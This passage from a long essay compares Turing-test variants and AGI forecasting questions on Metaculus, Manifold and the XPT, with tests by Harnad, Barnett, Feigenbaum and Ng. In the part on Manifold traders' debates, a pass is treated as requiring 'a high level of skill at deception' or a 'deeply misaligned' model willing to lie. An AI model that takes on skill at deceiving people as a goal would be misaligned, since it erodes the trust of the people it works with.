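The current wording, which Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces, lets participants in the Turing test send text, images and audio files, as people do in a messaging app. The organisers must instruct the judges to ask interesting and difficult questions that favour the humans, and to try to identify the computer. A judge could send a photo of the contents of a fridge and ask what to cook, or ask for a recording of the participant humming a song. A human confederate can easily photograph three raised fingers beside that morning's newspaper, while a machine has to forge the picture. But the condition doesn't require a phone or video call, so the machine has a little time to do it.

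Kurzweil and Kapor specified the number of judges, what the confederates should do and how to count the votes. The Metaculus condition specifies none of this, and a test counts if the site's administrators consider it well designed.

The second condition is an average score of at least 90% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Few if any people could score that high, since nobody is an expert in all 57, although the question describes its conditions as achievable by at least some humans. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market that copies an older wording of the Metaculus question, also requires 75% in every subject, so a system that averaged 93% but got 70% in virology would fail. Metaculus had dropped that requirement by March 2026.

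The third condition requires the system to solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises. The system gets one attempt per problem, and its program must pass every test case. If graders took the best of five independent attempts, a system with a 50% chance of solving each problem on any one attempt would score about 97% instead of about 50%.

Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU in September 2020 and APPS in 2021, so the conditions that use them must have been added after the question opened. The earliest forecasts were therefore about a different set of conditions.

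The last condition requires the system to assemble a 1:8 scale model of the Ferrari 312 T4, a 1979 Formula One car, or an equivalent model, given suitable hardware and instructions written for people. It has to find the right parts, work out from the instructions where they go, and fit them without breaking anything. The conditions set no time limit for the assembly.

As in the easier question, one unified system must do everything. For example, it should be able to name the parts of the car as it works.

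### Harnad's case for testing more than words

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had made the main argument for such additions about thirty years earlier, in response to a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese answering written questions in Chinese by following a rule book. The answers might be perfect even though the person understood none of them. Searle concluded that a computer could pass a typed test by manipulating symbols, without understanding anything.

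In *Other bodies, Other minds*, Harnad (1991) proposed a Total Turing Test that covers all of our linguistic and robotic capacities. To pass, a machine would have to pick out the objects its words refer to, connecting "apple" to apples and not only to other words. Harnad argued that this test is immune to Searle's Chinese room objection, because the person in the room only follows rules for turning symbols into other symbols, and seeing requires more than that.

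Harnad's second reason doesn't depend on Searle. More kinds of mechanism can pass a test that covers only part of what people can do, so passing it is weaker evidence that the machine works as a mind does. He therefore wanted the machine to do everything real people can do, in a way that people couldn't distinguish from how a real person does it. He cared much less about its appearance, and *Other Bodies, Other Minds* points out that film audiences had already accepted the tin robots of *Star Wars*. He conceded that no Turing test, however complete, could guarantee that a machine has a mind.

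Harnad later ranked the possible tests in *Minds, Machines and Turing*. Tests of "toy" fragments of human ability are at the bottom, followed by the ordinary typed test, which he called the pen-pal test, then the full robotic test, and finally a test in which the machine's internal workings must match ours as well. The Metaculus conditions fall between the pen-pal test and the robotic one. Sending picture and sound files gives the judge some evidence that the machine can see and hear, but the judge never watches it act in the world. The model car condition does require action, but only on a single task, which Harnad would presumably have classed as a toy fragment. His own standard was a machine that a person could know for a lifetime without finding it different from anyone else.

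Robert French disagreed that the typed test needed strengthening. His *Peeking Behind the Screen* (2000) argues that the typed test, if judges administer it rigorously, is already too hard to be useful, because only something that had lived a human life in a human body could pass. He compared it to a strength test that people pass only by lifting a 25-tonne rock. Anyone who lifted the rock would certainly be strong, but nobody ever will, so the test can't help us tell strong people from weak ones.

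If French was right, images and audio should hardly affect the date of the first pass, since a machine that could handle two hours of hard typed questions would already have nearly everything it needed. Language models are evidence against his view, at least for short tests, because they converse well without ever having had a body. They also make Harnad's worry more concrete, since their conversational ability is now far ahead of robots' manual skill.

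### The model car probably decides the date

Language models have met the knowledge condition, with leading models scoring above 90% on MMLU since 2024. The programming condition is less clear, but only because there is no recorded result. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of a 2025 forecasting post, GPT-4o and o3 came closest on language and reasoning and were well behind on robotics and coding, but the assessment of coding is out of date. Leading models now complete software jobs much harder than an interview exercise, so they could probably score 90% on APPS. However, developers have largely moved on to harder benchmarks, so someone may have to run APPS specially.

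GPT-4.5's wins in five-minute typed games don't satisfy the Turing test condition, because the games were far too short and had no pictures or sound. Still, the model car seems the harder of the two remaining conditions. A language model can read the instructions and explain where each part goes, but getting a tiny screw into a plastic chassis takes touch and control, and robots have far less data for learning those skills than the trillions of words on the web that language models learn from.

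The question's forecast is a poor guide to the Turing test because the system must also meet three other conditions. Suppose a forecaster's median dates are 2026 for knowledge and programming together, 2028 for the Turing test and 2033 for building the car. The chance that a system has met every condition by 2033 can't be higher than the 50% chance that a robot has built the car by then, so the combined median can't be earlier than 2033, five years after the median for the Turing test.

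The median date for meeting all four conditions will usually be later than the latest median for any one of them. If the chances by 2033 are 95% for knowledge and programming together, 85% for the Turing test and 50% for the car, and the three are independent, the chance of meeting them all is 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.50, or about 40%. If a machine passed the Turing test tomorrow, the 85% would become 100%, but the combined chance would rise only to 47.5%. The combined median would still be later than 2033 and would depend mainly on the car.

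The actual forecasts show a similar gap. In October 2025, the median was 10 May 2029 for Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), which covers only a Turing test, and June 2033 for the question with four conditions. The question with more conditions has the later date, as one would expect, but the four-year difference can't all be attributed to robotics, because the two tests have different rules and only 175 people had answered the first question, compared with about 1,800 for the second.

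### Passing reliably, but only once

The Turing test condition requires that a system "reliably pass" but accepts "a single demonstration". These are compatible if the demonstration is large enough, since one experiment with thirty judges could show that a system passes reliably. But one evening with a small panel might also count as a demonstration, and it would be much weaker evidence of reliability.

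Suppose an observer thinks a system is equally likely to be good, with a 90% chance of passing a small test, or mediocre, with a 30% chance. After one pass, the observer should put the chance that the system is good at 75%. If the developer could try up to five times and announce only a success, a mediocre system would have an 83% chance of producing one. After such an announcement, the observer should be only about 55% confident that the system is good, up from 50%. A question that accepts one success will tend to resolve earlier than one that requires reliability.

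It could even resolve without a Turing test. Manifold's copy lists three ways to settle the question, whichever comes first:

- somebody directly demonstrates a system that meets all four conditions;
- the developers make a confident and credible statement that an existing system can meet them;
- a committee of the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decides by majority vote.

The official date is then the day the system and its abilities first became public, which could be well before anyone agreed that it qualified. A forecaster who expects a company to make such a statement, and the administrators to believe it, should give an earlier date than one who expects the administrators to wait for a judged test and an assembled model Ferrari.

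### How the forecast has moved

The range in the table below covers the middle half of the community's probability.

| Time of forecast | Community median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1 January 2032 | July 2027 – April 2043 |
| February 2025 | 4 April 2030 | October 2026 – April 2038 |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 – June 2045 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | — |
| Spring 2026 | February 2033 | March 2029 – June 2041 |
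| July 2026 | 8 November 2030 | March 2028 – October 2036 |

Metaculus forecasters brought the median forward by 21 months in the two months after December 2024, then pushed it back by more than three years. In late October 2025, the median on this question was more than seven and a half years away, while the median on Anthony's weakly general question was only two years away. FutureSearch found that many well-known forecasters also moved their AGI dates later between 2025 and 2026, but that everyone in its comparison who updated between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. The Metaculus median hardly changed at first. That spring, the median date was still February 2033, slightly later than it had been in March.

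By July the forecast was more than two years earlier, and Metaculus showed the same figure, from about 1,900 forecasters, in October. If the car is the condition that decides the date, better conversation alone can't explain a change of that size. Forecasters must have become more optimistic about robots, about AI speeding up robotics research, or about how generously someone will interpret the conditions. Or many may just be predicting when AGI will arrive and paying little attention to the car. On Longterm Wiki's copy from March, the listed factors with the most votes were a Chinese war with Taiwan and strong American regulation of AI companies, which would affect almost any forecast about AI.

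The combined forecast sets a minimum for the Turing test forecast, because the chance that a system has met one condition can't be lower than the chance that it has met all four. Anyone who accepts the July figures must therefore give at least a 25% chance that a system will meet the Turing test condition by late March 2028 and at least a 50% chance by 8 November 2030, though both chances could be much higher.

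### A near copy without the robot

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put a very similar question to a different group. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October and included 80 superforecasters, who had strong records on shorter-run questions, and 89 experts in various fields. Participants made individual forecasts, then argued in teams and revised them, as Hadshar describes in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* The institute couldn't wait decades to find out who was right, so it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting the forecasts of other skilled forecasters.

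The tournament asked when the first unified system would reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level APPS problems, and learn *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less. The first three conditions closely resemble those of the general AI question, and the fourth replaces its car task with the Atari game from the weakly general question. Hadshar considers the combination harder than the weakly general question and easier than the general one.

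The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2097. Nine of the experts who answered specialised in AI, and their median was also 2046. Only about 40% of the superforecasters and a quarter of the experts answered the question.

When the tournament closed on 31 October 2022, the median forecast on Metaculus for its own, harder question was 2040. The superforecasters expected the easier set of abilities to arrive twenty years later than that. Replacing the robot with a video game should have made their date earlier, but the difference between the two groups of forecasters was far larger than any effect of the wording.

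Those who expected an early date pointed mainly to recent language models. One team thought that if models kept improving as quickly as they had from GPT-2 to GPT-3, a system might meet the Turing test requirement within a decade. Others cited Gato, a DeepMind model that could handle many tasks, as proof that a unified system was possible. Some deferred to Kurzweil, the Metaculus community and others who had spent longer on the subject.

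One argument for a late date was that predictions about AI had been optimistic for about 75 years, and that earlier methods had also improved quickly before reaching their limits. One team compared the problem to driverless cars, where solving the first 90% had taken about 10% of the work. Another argument was that even the best systems were still highly specialised, which an adversarial Turing test would presumably expose.

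Several forecasters also objected to combining the four conditions. One team noted that probably nobody would set out to build a system with exactly these abilities, so they might only appear together as a by-product of a much better system. Even then, its developers might not test it on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Another team warned that the question might never resolve if researchers chose a different game. Some of the latest predicted dates were not based on how hard AI is to build. One team's upper estimate was that no system would ever qualify, because the team put the chance of human extinction above 5%.

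Discussion brought the superforecasters' forecasts closer together, but not the AI specialists'. Over the tournament, the standard deviation of median dates fell by 38% among the superforecasters and rose by 35% among the specialists. The superforecasters' agreement isn't strong evidence that they were right, especially as reciprocal scoring gave them a reason to converge.

The superforecasters' date already looks much too late. The typical superforecaster gave only a 5% chance that a system would meet all four conditions before 2035. The forecasts closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and systems have since met or come close to meeting the knowledge and programming conditions. The superforecasters' record since then also gives no reason to prefer their date to the experts'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*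 examines 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

The superforecasters also regarded these four abilities as well short of AGI. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, where AGI meant that cheap AI could fully replace human labour or had transformed the world to a similar degree. Yet those who had answered the tournament question gave a 50% chance that a system would meet all four conditions by 2060. The survey didn't reward accuracy, and its answers weren't very consistent. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, but 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. That inconsistency is too small to explain the gap between 13% and 50%.

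Some Manifold traders take a similar view of the Metaculus version, even with its robot requirement. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* resolves to yes if the market's creator finds it absurd to call the first qualifying system AGI. The price implied a 76% chance of yes, but the market was tiny and its result depends on one person's opinion.

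## The long, informed, adversarial test

A forecaster who wants a date for the Turing test alone needs a question that doesn't also require an AI to pass exams or assemble a model car. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher and forecaster, posted one on Metaculus on 19 July 2022. He offered it as a clearer and more thorough definition of AGI than one he had used before.

### Who takes part, and for how long

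Barnett accepts a Turing test in any format and any media as long as the participants can communicate in natural language, so a typed chat would do and so would a video call. He then adds the conditions in the question's title, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?*

- Long: the AI communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours.
- Informed: every judge and every confederate has an expert-level understanding of contemporary AI and of the ways in which it fails.
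- Adversarial: the judges do their best to expose the machine, and the confederates do their best to show that they are human.

The judges and confederates are in effect one team. All of them should understand that their only role is to make the machine lose.

An expert judge might bury an instruction in a long pasted text and see which participant obeys it. The confederates' expertise also matters, because a person who knows what machines sound like can avoid sounding like one. Cynthia Clay, whom three judges mistook for a computer in 1991, might have answered questions about Shakespeare less fully if she had known that complete answers can seem mechanical.

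The 2002 bet requires two hours with each judge, but the length condition here requires only two hours of communication with the judges. Ten judges who questioned the machine in turn for 12 minutes each would arguably satisfy it, and each would have less time than a Loebner judge had in the 2010s.

### The pass rule

The machine passes if at least 50% of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the confederates. The judges don't have to give scores, since any verdict that implies a ranking is enough. Barnett's example has five confederates, so a judge counts toward the 50% by rating the machine as more human than at least one of them. If each judge names the most likely impostor among the six participants, the machine passes when at least half of the judges name a human.

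If the machine imitates a human perfectly, the judges can only guess, and each has a one in six chance of naming it. The machine passes even if half the judges name it, which is three times the rate expected by chance. On a panel of ten, it fails only if six or more judges name it, which would happen about 0.2% of the time. In a single trial under the rules of the 2002 bet, it would fail by chance about 44% of the time.

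Imperfect machines also benefit. If each judge has a 40% chance of identifying the machine, it passes a panel of ten about 83% of the time. With a hundred judges, 50 correct identifications would be about nine standard deviations above the 17 expected from guessing. The judges would clearly have found a real difference, but the machine would still pass.

Barnett didn't fix the number of confederates, and the rule's leniency depends heavily on it.

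| Confederates | Humans the machine must outrank | Chance that a guessing judge ranks it too low | Half the judges, as a multiple of that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 33% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 25% | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 17% | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 29% | 1.75 |
| 10 | 2 | 18% | 2.75 |

An organiser could make the test much easier or harder just by choosing how many human confederates to invite. Five is the most lenient number, because adding a sixth doubles the number of people the machine must outrank. With only one confederate, the rule becomes the ordinary three-party standard of a 50% win rate, and a perfect imitation would fail half the time before any odd-numbered panel of judges.

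Samotsvety (2023), a forecasting group that published its own AGI timelines, based its test on the Metaculus question but made it stricter. The machine has to do about as well as a person in the top 5% who can consult experts, and at least half the judges must rate it above a third of the confederates. With five confederates, it would have to outrank at least two. Judges who guessed would rank it too low a third of the time. The rule would allow up to half the judges to do so, which is only one and a half times the chance rate.

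### Hard conditions with an easy pass rule

Barnett's test combines severe conditions with a lenient pass rule, which is reasonable if the purpose is to date AGI. Experts with two hours will probably notice something, perhaps a pet phrase or a suspiciously even typing speed, and under a strict rule the result could depend on such minor details. Under Barnett's rule, a machine can pass even if it is somewhat recognisable, but not if it has a weakness that most experts know how to expose.

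It can also be too lenient. Suppose a machine has three serious weaknesses and a different tenth of the judges discovers each one. Those judges all name the machine and the remaining 70% guess, so about 42% name it in total and it usually passes. The judges would catch this machine if they compared notes before voting, which the criteria don't forbid.

Leniency also doesn't help a machine with a trivial flaw that every expert knows about. The whole panel may recognise a model that answers a question about nerve agents with a stiff lecture, however intelligent it is. Samotsvety conceded that judges might still identify an AGI long after it had become very capable and economically valuable. A comment on the forum version of *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* adds that, conversely, an AI could pass the test and still have little economic effect, because of regulation or because it costs more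 than human labour.

### A median that moves with the calendar

The community median on Metaculus moved from 10 March 2029 in August 2025 to 11 April in September and 10 May in October, and stayed there in November. Between August and October, the number of forecasters rose only from 174 to 175. The shift probably reflects the passing of time more than new thinking about AI.

The October forecast put the middle half of the probability between 9 November 2026 and October 2033. This implies perhaps a 55% chance that a machine will pass by the end of 2029. Yet forecasters gave 85% in Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor* (2020), even though the bet has a stricter pass rule. Expert judges may explain some of the difference, and so may the bet's committee, which will run the test, whereas the long, informed, adversarial test needs a volunteer to run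 it. Some of the gap may only reflect who answered, since the bet's question had three times as many forecasters.

### Manifold's "AGI When?" market

Manifold bases its countdown to AGI, the Big Clock, on a market called *AGI When? [High Quality Turing Test]*. The market resolves to the year in which a system exists that is capable of passing a high-quality, adversarial Turing test. Manifold describes its criteria as a draft and refers traders to Barnett's question or the Kurzweil–Kapor bet for details. Barnett requires a published report of a pass, but Manifold's wording would in principle let an untested system count. Manifold didn't explain how anyone would establish that such a system was capable of passing.

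The year at the top of the market is easy to misread because it is a mean, while Metaculus shows a median. If traders put 70% on 2028 and 30% on 2049, the median is 2028 but the mean is about 2034. Moving another ten points to 2049 adds two years to the mean and does not change the median. In spring 2025 a trader noticed that the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 added up to 62% although Manifold was displaying 2031, and another explained that the site was averaging the years. The final bracket also covers every later year, so the mean is cut off at about 2050.

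The comments and trading volumes on the market don't fit the dates of two saved copies. The copies, saved in December 2025 and May 2026, show 2032 and 2046, which would be a slide of 14 years in five months. But when Manifold displayed 2032, traders had exchanged about 650,000 mana and were discussing OpenAI's o1 model, which came out in September 2024. By April 2025 the volume was 970,000 mana and Manifold displayed 2031. The copy with 2046 lacks comments from February 2026 that appear beside lower figures, so it is probably older than those comments. Manifold most likely displayed 2032 in late 2024, 2031 in April 2025, 2034 in May, 2046 at some point in the following months, and then 2036 to 2038 in early 2026.

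Averaging can't explain the 2046 date. No bracket goes beyond 2050, so a mean of 2046 requires at least half the probability to be on 2042 or later. Manifold's market on the Kurzweil–Kapor bet was at 52% in November 2025. If passing the test in that bet would also count for "AGI When?", at least 52% of the probability belongs on 2029 or earlier, and the mean can't be later than about 2039, even with all the rest in the last bracket. The two markets would be consistent if traders assumed that "AGI When?" requires a much harder test, but its description lists the bet as one possible standard.

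Thin trading is a more plausible explanation. An early participant complained that one person could swing the expected year if nobody was ready to push it back. At the time, shares in 2043 cost three times as much as those in 2042 or 2044, and the price for 2043 jumped to 13% while he was commenting. Correcting such a price could tie up a trader's play money for decades. In early 2026, the year displayed on Manifold varied between 2036 and 2038 while the comments stayed the same. Meanwhile, the forecasters in FutureSearch's comparison were, if anything, moving their AGI forecasts earlier. The swings in the displayed year are therefore poor evidence that informed people changed their expectations.

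### The traders' quarrel over the test

The description of "AGI When?" lists what a machine would need to pass: broad knowledge of the world, mastery of language, common sense, reasoning at least as good as a person's, and "a high level of skill at deception". Most people would expect a human-level AI to have the first four, but much of the traders' disagreement is about deception.

A separate series of yes/no markets, which included Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, used a general definition of AGI with no test attached. In spring 2025, after the creator of the series had deleted their account, Daniel Reeves, who runs the market on the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, suggested resolving the series in line with "AGI When?". He thought everyone at least agreed that passing a long, informed, adversarial test was necessary for AGI, if perhaps not sufficient, but several traders disagreed.

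One of them argued that the test would produce many false positives and many false negatives. The more judges know about the shortcomings of systems that are nearly AGI, he said, the more likely they are to identify a real AGI as a machine. He expected judges to rely on trick questions that would be useless two years later and that many humans would also fail. His point about knowledgeable judges is good, but his point about trick questions is weaker. Judges can invent new ones for each test, and under Barnett's rule a trick question that makes a confederate look like a machine helps the machine. Only a question that people can answer and an otherwise human-level AI can't would produce a false negative.

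Others objected to requiring an AI to pretend to be human. One trader expected a test of deception to resolve a year or two late, because the first AGIs will probably come from big laboratories that try to stop their models from deceiving people. Some months earlier, someone had made a similar point on "AGI When?", arguing that judges could easily spot an AGI that always told the truth or never swore, however intelligent it was. One reply was that an AGI can pass by definition, but that holds only if the definition includes the willingness to lie, or if someone is prepared to train a version that will. In February 2026 a trader sold his shares because he thought a pass required both somebody to organise the test and somebody to build a leading model that was "deeply misaligned", and that this would delay the result by years.

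The objections to treating the test as sufficient were mostly about abilities that a conversation may not reveal. The abandoned series defined AGI partly by the ability to learn quickly and from experience, and its defenders wanted to keep that requirement. Another trader objected that the test left out long-term autonomy, the ability to plan and carry out a whole job. Reeves himself preferred the criterion of a "drop-in remote worker", a phrase he took from the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Such an AI could do everything a person can do through a computer, including video calls, at least as well. He still doubted that anything less than AGI would pass the test, and he was betting accordingly.

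The quarrel coincided with news that judges in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games had picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had a persona. One trader called this strong evidence that AI could pass the full test or soon would, despite the difference in length. Another, who had played the game online, was unimpressed by the judges because they had done worse than chance. Reversing their verdicts would have made them right 73% of the time, so they were apparently responding to a real difference between the model and the people but misinterpreting it. An expert who knew what the difference was could use it to identify the machine.

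The prices were close despite the disagreement about definitions. The abandoned series gave a 65% chance of AGI before 2030, and "AGI When?" gave a 62% chance of a system that could pass the test by then. Either the traders expected the two events at about the same time, or those who cared about the difference weren't trading enough to move the prices further apart.

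## Tests that keep the interview but drop the pretence of being human

Examiners can interview a machine and several people with the same questions and mark their answers, so the machine has no reason to pretend to be human. Anthony (2016) proposed an exam of this kind on Metaculus in *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?*, three years before he wrote the "weakly general" question.

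### A two-hour exam against three graduate students

Three expert interviewers examine one machine and three graduate students, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. Someone other than the interviewers chooses the students from the top 25 research universities. According to the wording that Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030* copies, the interviewers send all four the same series of questions over two hours, as text, images, speech or another format. They choose the questions and design them to favour the students. A disinterested third party then marks the answers without knowing whose they are. The machine passes if it outscores at least two of the three students.

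Everyone may use the internet, but nobody may consult other people, and the students can't consult the machine they are competing against. In 2016 these rules were enough to ensure that the exam compared students with a machine. Taken literally, they would now let a student paste every question into a rival company's chatbot, and the exam would then compare one AI with another. The Manifold market's creator therefore banned the use of other AI systems. Ordinary web searches are still allowed, but the organisers should try to hide any AI-written answers that appear above the results.

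A machine exactly as good as the students would be equally likely to finish in any of the four places. It passes if it comes first or second, so it would have a 50% chance of passing one sitting and an 87.5% chance of passing at least one of three.

The pass rule also rewards breadth. Suppose each subject carries a third of the marks, and each student scores 90% in their own subject and 45% in the other two, for a total of 60%. A machine that scores 65% in every subject beats all three students, although it is 25 points behind the specialist in each subject. The interviewers can reduce this advantage by asking about other topics, since they aren't limited to the students' subjects.

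Because the questions must be identical, an interviewer who notices a shaky answer from the machine can't follow up on it, as a judge in a Turing test would, without asking the students the same thing. The Manifold version at least says the interviewers may think of new questions during the exam.

### A 96% forecast for an exam nobody has given

In autumn 2024 the median forecast of a pass on Anthony's question was 97.5%, but the mean of the 1,386 forecasts was only 83.2%. At least half the forecasters were therefore almost sure of a pass, while the lower half must have averaged about 67%. The community forecast was 96% in both September and November 2025, and by November there were about 2,800 forecasters.

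Manifold's version, which has a 2030 deadline, stood at 74% in both April 2025 and May 2026. Total trading was only about 1,800 mana on both dates, so hardly anyone had traded in between, and the unchanged price isn't evidence that informed opinion stayed the same through a year of AI progress. If nobody gives the exam, the market's creator will resolve it to his or her own probability that an existing system could pass, so the price is partly a forecast of one person's opinion.

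Current systems would probably pass. *What AI scores while we can still keep score* reports that in July 2026, AI systems scored 42 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad under the same official grading as the human contestants. Few graduate students could do that, especially those in subjects other than mathematics.

Olympiad problems are a narrow sample, but AIs have also done well at forecasting real events. In the Metaculus Cup, people and AIs forecast the same events and earn points for accuracy. An AI won for the first time in September 2026, against hundreds of entrants. Other AIs finished second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The answers didn't exist when the forecasts were made, so the AIs couldn't have memorised them.

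Unlike either contest, though, the parity exam is designed to favour people. Interviewers who knew where current models are weak could fill two hours with cluttered photographs, unfamiliar visual puzzles and recordings in which the timing of a sound matters. An exam aimed closely enough at those weaknesses might still defeat a leading model. But the machine only has to beat two students, who must answer the same odd questions under time pressure, and most panels would probably find it hard to keep it in third place.

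Nobody seems to have given the exam in this form. A likely reason is that few people would learn much from the result, since developers already publish scores on harder problems and most forecasters assume an AI would pass. The effort required can't be the main obstacle, because one sitting needs only seven people and an afternoon, plus some time for marking, while a single trial of the Kurzweil–Kapor test takes 24 hours of interviews.

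Metaculus has also asked about a lower standard, parity with schoolchildren. The community forecast was 26% for *If tested, would GPT-3 demonstrate text-based intelligence parity with human 4th graders?* and 19% for *If tested, would the most powerful question-answering AI system as of 2022-06-01*, which used fifth graders. Metaculus resolved both as ambiguous. The words "if tested" let people forecast an ability before anyone organises a test, but someone still has to run one to get a result.

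### Feigenbaum's test against an elite scientist

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist and pioneer of expert systems, wanted to test depth instead of breadth. He liked the Turing test but thought it forced the judge to give a single verdict on many kinds of ability. A machine that matched Einstein at devising physical theories would fail if it handled ordinary language badly.

*Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 2003) proposes a test that limits the conversation to professional work. The organisers choose three fields in advance from natural science, engineering and medicine, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field, the machine competes with a member of the US National Academies, and another member from the same field is the judge. The judge sets problems and asks for explanations or theories, as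 one might with a colleague. The organisers can require everyone to use the field's jargon, so that the machine doesn't need a full command of everyday language.

Feigenbaum's test removes most of the pretence of being human, because an astrophysicist acting as judge has little reason to ask about a contestant's childhood. But the judge still has to decide which contestant is the computer, so the verdict reflects the quality of the answers only indirectly. Feigenbaum noticed that this creates a problem, since an "ultraintelligent" computer would be easy to spot because it would offer theories that no human had reached.

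The machine passes if the judge in one of the three fields can't reliably tell the contestants apart. Feigenbaum took the one-in-three threshold from the computer scientist Jim Gray, who had set researchers the goal of winning the imitation game 30% of the time. Feigenbaum also described the standard as whether the judge can do better than chance, which is a different requirement, because a judge who is right 70% of the time does better than chance but is hardly reliable.

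Even if "better than chance" is the standard, the result depends on how many games the organisers hold. Suppose they hold 20 in each field and count the judges as successful only if guessing would have less than a 5% chance of doing at least as well. The judges then need 15 correct answers. If they can identify the machine 70% of the time, they have about a 42% chance of reaching 15 in a given field, and a 93% chance of falling short in at least one field. With 100 games in each field, the chance of falling short in at least one drops to about 2%. Feigenbaum suggested repeating the game with different pairs of Academy members, so 100 games in astrophysics could require 200 eminent astrophysicists.

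Feigenbaum considered his test more manageable than Turing's because computer scientists understood reasoning much better than how to give a machine broad knowledge. But language models could chat about almost anything for five minutes well before they could reason like a specialist. They acquired their knowledge from text, as Feigenbaum had hoped a machine might. He wanted a machine to start with an elementary textbook and read its way up through a field, with people supplying no more than a tenth of what it learned.

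He also proposed an extended version for a machine that keeps up with new research. The machine would take the test twice over four years, reading the latest literature in between, and would have to pass once. That would give some evidence of the continued learning that several Manifold traders considered essential to AGI.

It would be hard to treat the date of a pass as the date of human-level AI. Nearly everyone would fail the test, including most scientists, so in one respect the standard is far above ordinary human ability. But a machine needs to succeed in only one of the three fields, so it could pass by matching the best astrophysicists while knowing no biology.

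### Ng's test of several days' work

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which judges set work that lasts for days (Ng 2026, *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*). Two hours of questions, however difficult, can't show whether a machine can learn a job and keep doing it properly.

The candidate, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a browser and software such as Zoom, much like a remote worker without a webcam. The judge designs several days of work and doesn't reveal it in advance. In Ng's example, the candidate trains as a call centre operator and then takes calls, with feedback along the way. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

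Ng argued that imitating people's typing errors may have helped programs in the Loebner contest more than intelligence did. He also made the common complaint that developers tune their models to fixed benchmarks. His own test still lets the judge ask for anything, but the program no longer has to fool the judge, because he thought the main purpose of AI development was to produce useful work.

He also wanted to stop companies from lowering the standard for AGI so that they could claim to have achieved it. He thought the hype was misleading students about what to study and executives about which projects to fund. He hoped for a competition and said it would be good if every system failed, because that would reduce the risk of an investment bubble.

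Ng's letter leaves out most of what a forecaster would need, including the number of judges and tasks and how to compare two performances. The number of tasks matters most. A system that can do 70% of the jobs a judge might choose has a 70% chance of passing on one job chosen at random, but only a 17% chance of passing on all of five. A successful week in a call centre would show only that a system can do that job, whereas Ng defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Definitions based entirely on jobs and tasks take the idea of testing AI on work much further.

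| | Parity exam | Feigenbaum's test | Turing-AGI Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparison | Three graduate students | A National Academy member in each of three fields | A skilled professional |
| Who judges | A third party marks blind; three experts set the questions | Another Academy member in the same field | A judge who designs the work |
| What is judged | Exam answers | Which contestant is the computer, based on expert discussion | Performance over several days |
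| Pass rule | Outscore at least two students | One of three judges can't reliably tell | Do the work as well as a skilled human |

### What judges gain and miss by marking answers

Marking a machine's answers avoids penalising it for being better than people. A machine in a Turing test has to hide how fast it does arithmetic and that it knows Norway's population, but in the parity exam both abilities can earn marks. Samotsvety's concern that judges might still recognise an AI long after it had become economically valuable doesn't apply to a fairly marked exam. The date of the first pass also wouldn't depend on whether anyone was willing to build a machine that was good at deceiving judges.

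Sounding human may still be an advantage. A marker who recognises a chatbot's prose is no longer marking blind and may be harsher or more generous. The organisers could have somebody rewrite every answer in the same plain style. The problem is harder to fix in Ng's call centre, because callers who realise they are talking to a machine may hang up, which would hurt the machine's results even if its advice was excellent.

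Social understanding is more likely to go untested. Examiners tend to prefer questions they can mark consistently, and two markers will agree about a proof more often than about how to comfort a grieving friend. A judge in a Turing test can tell a joke, take offence, or hint at something and see whether the other participant understands. The parity interviewers could ask about such things, but they would then need a way to mark tact. Feigenbaum's test excludes almost all social understanding by using technical jargon. Ng's test covers much of it, at least when the job involves dealing with angry customers.

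Adding up marks also lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Suppose a machine answers nine of an exam's ten equally weighted questions perfectly but gets nothing for the tenth, which is about what happens next in a short video that any child could follow. It scores 90% and beats students who average 75%. In an adversarial Turing test, the tenth question alone might expose it.

The judge in a Turing test can act on a weakness without knowing what it is. If one participant's stories about an ordinary week seem slightly wrong, the judge can vote on that impression. An exam, by contrast, can detect a missing ability only if somebody thinks to set a question that needs it and the marker takes off enough points for the failure.

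## What happens when the test is run

In the best-known recent experiments, judges voted mostly on vague impressions, and they picked one model as the human over a real person in almost three quarters of its games. Jones and Bergen released the results of their five-minute games in March 2025. Fourteen months later, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added a set of 15-minute games. The hardest forecasting questions call for two-hour conversations, eight times as long.

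### Five-minute games with students and online participants

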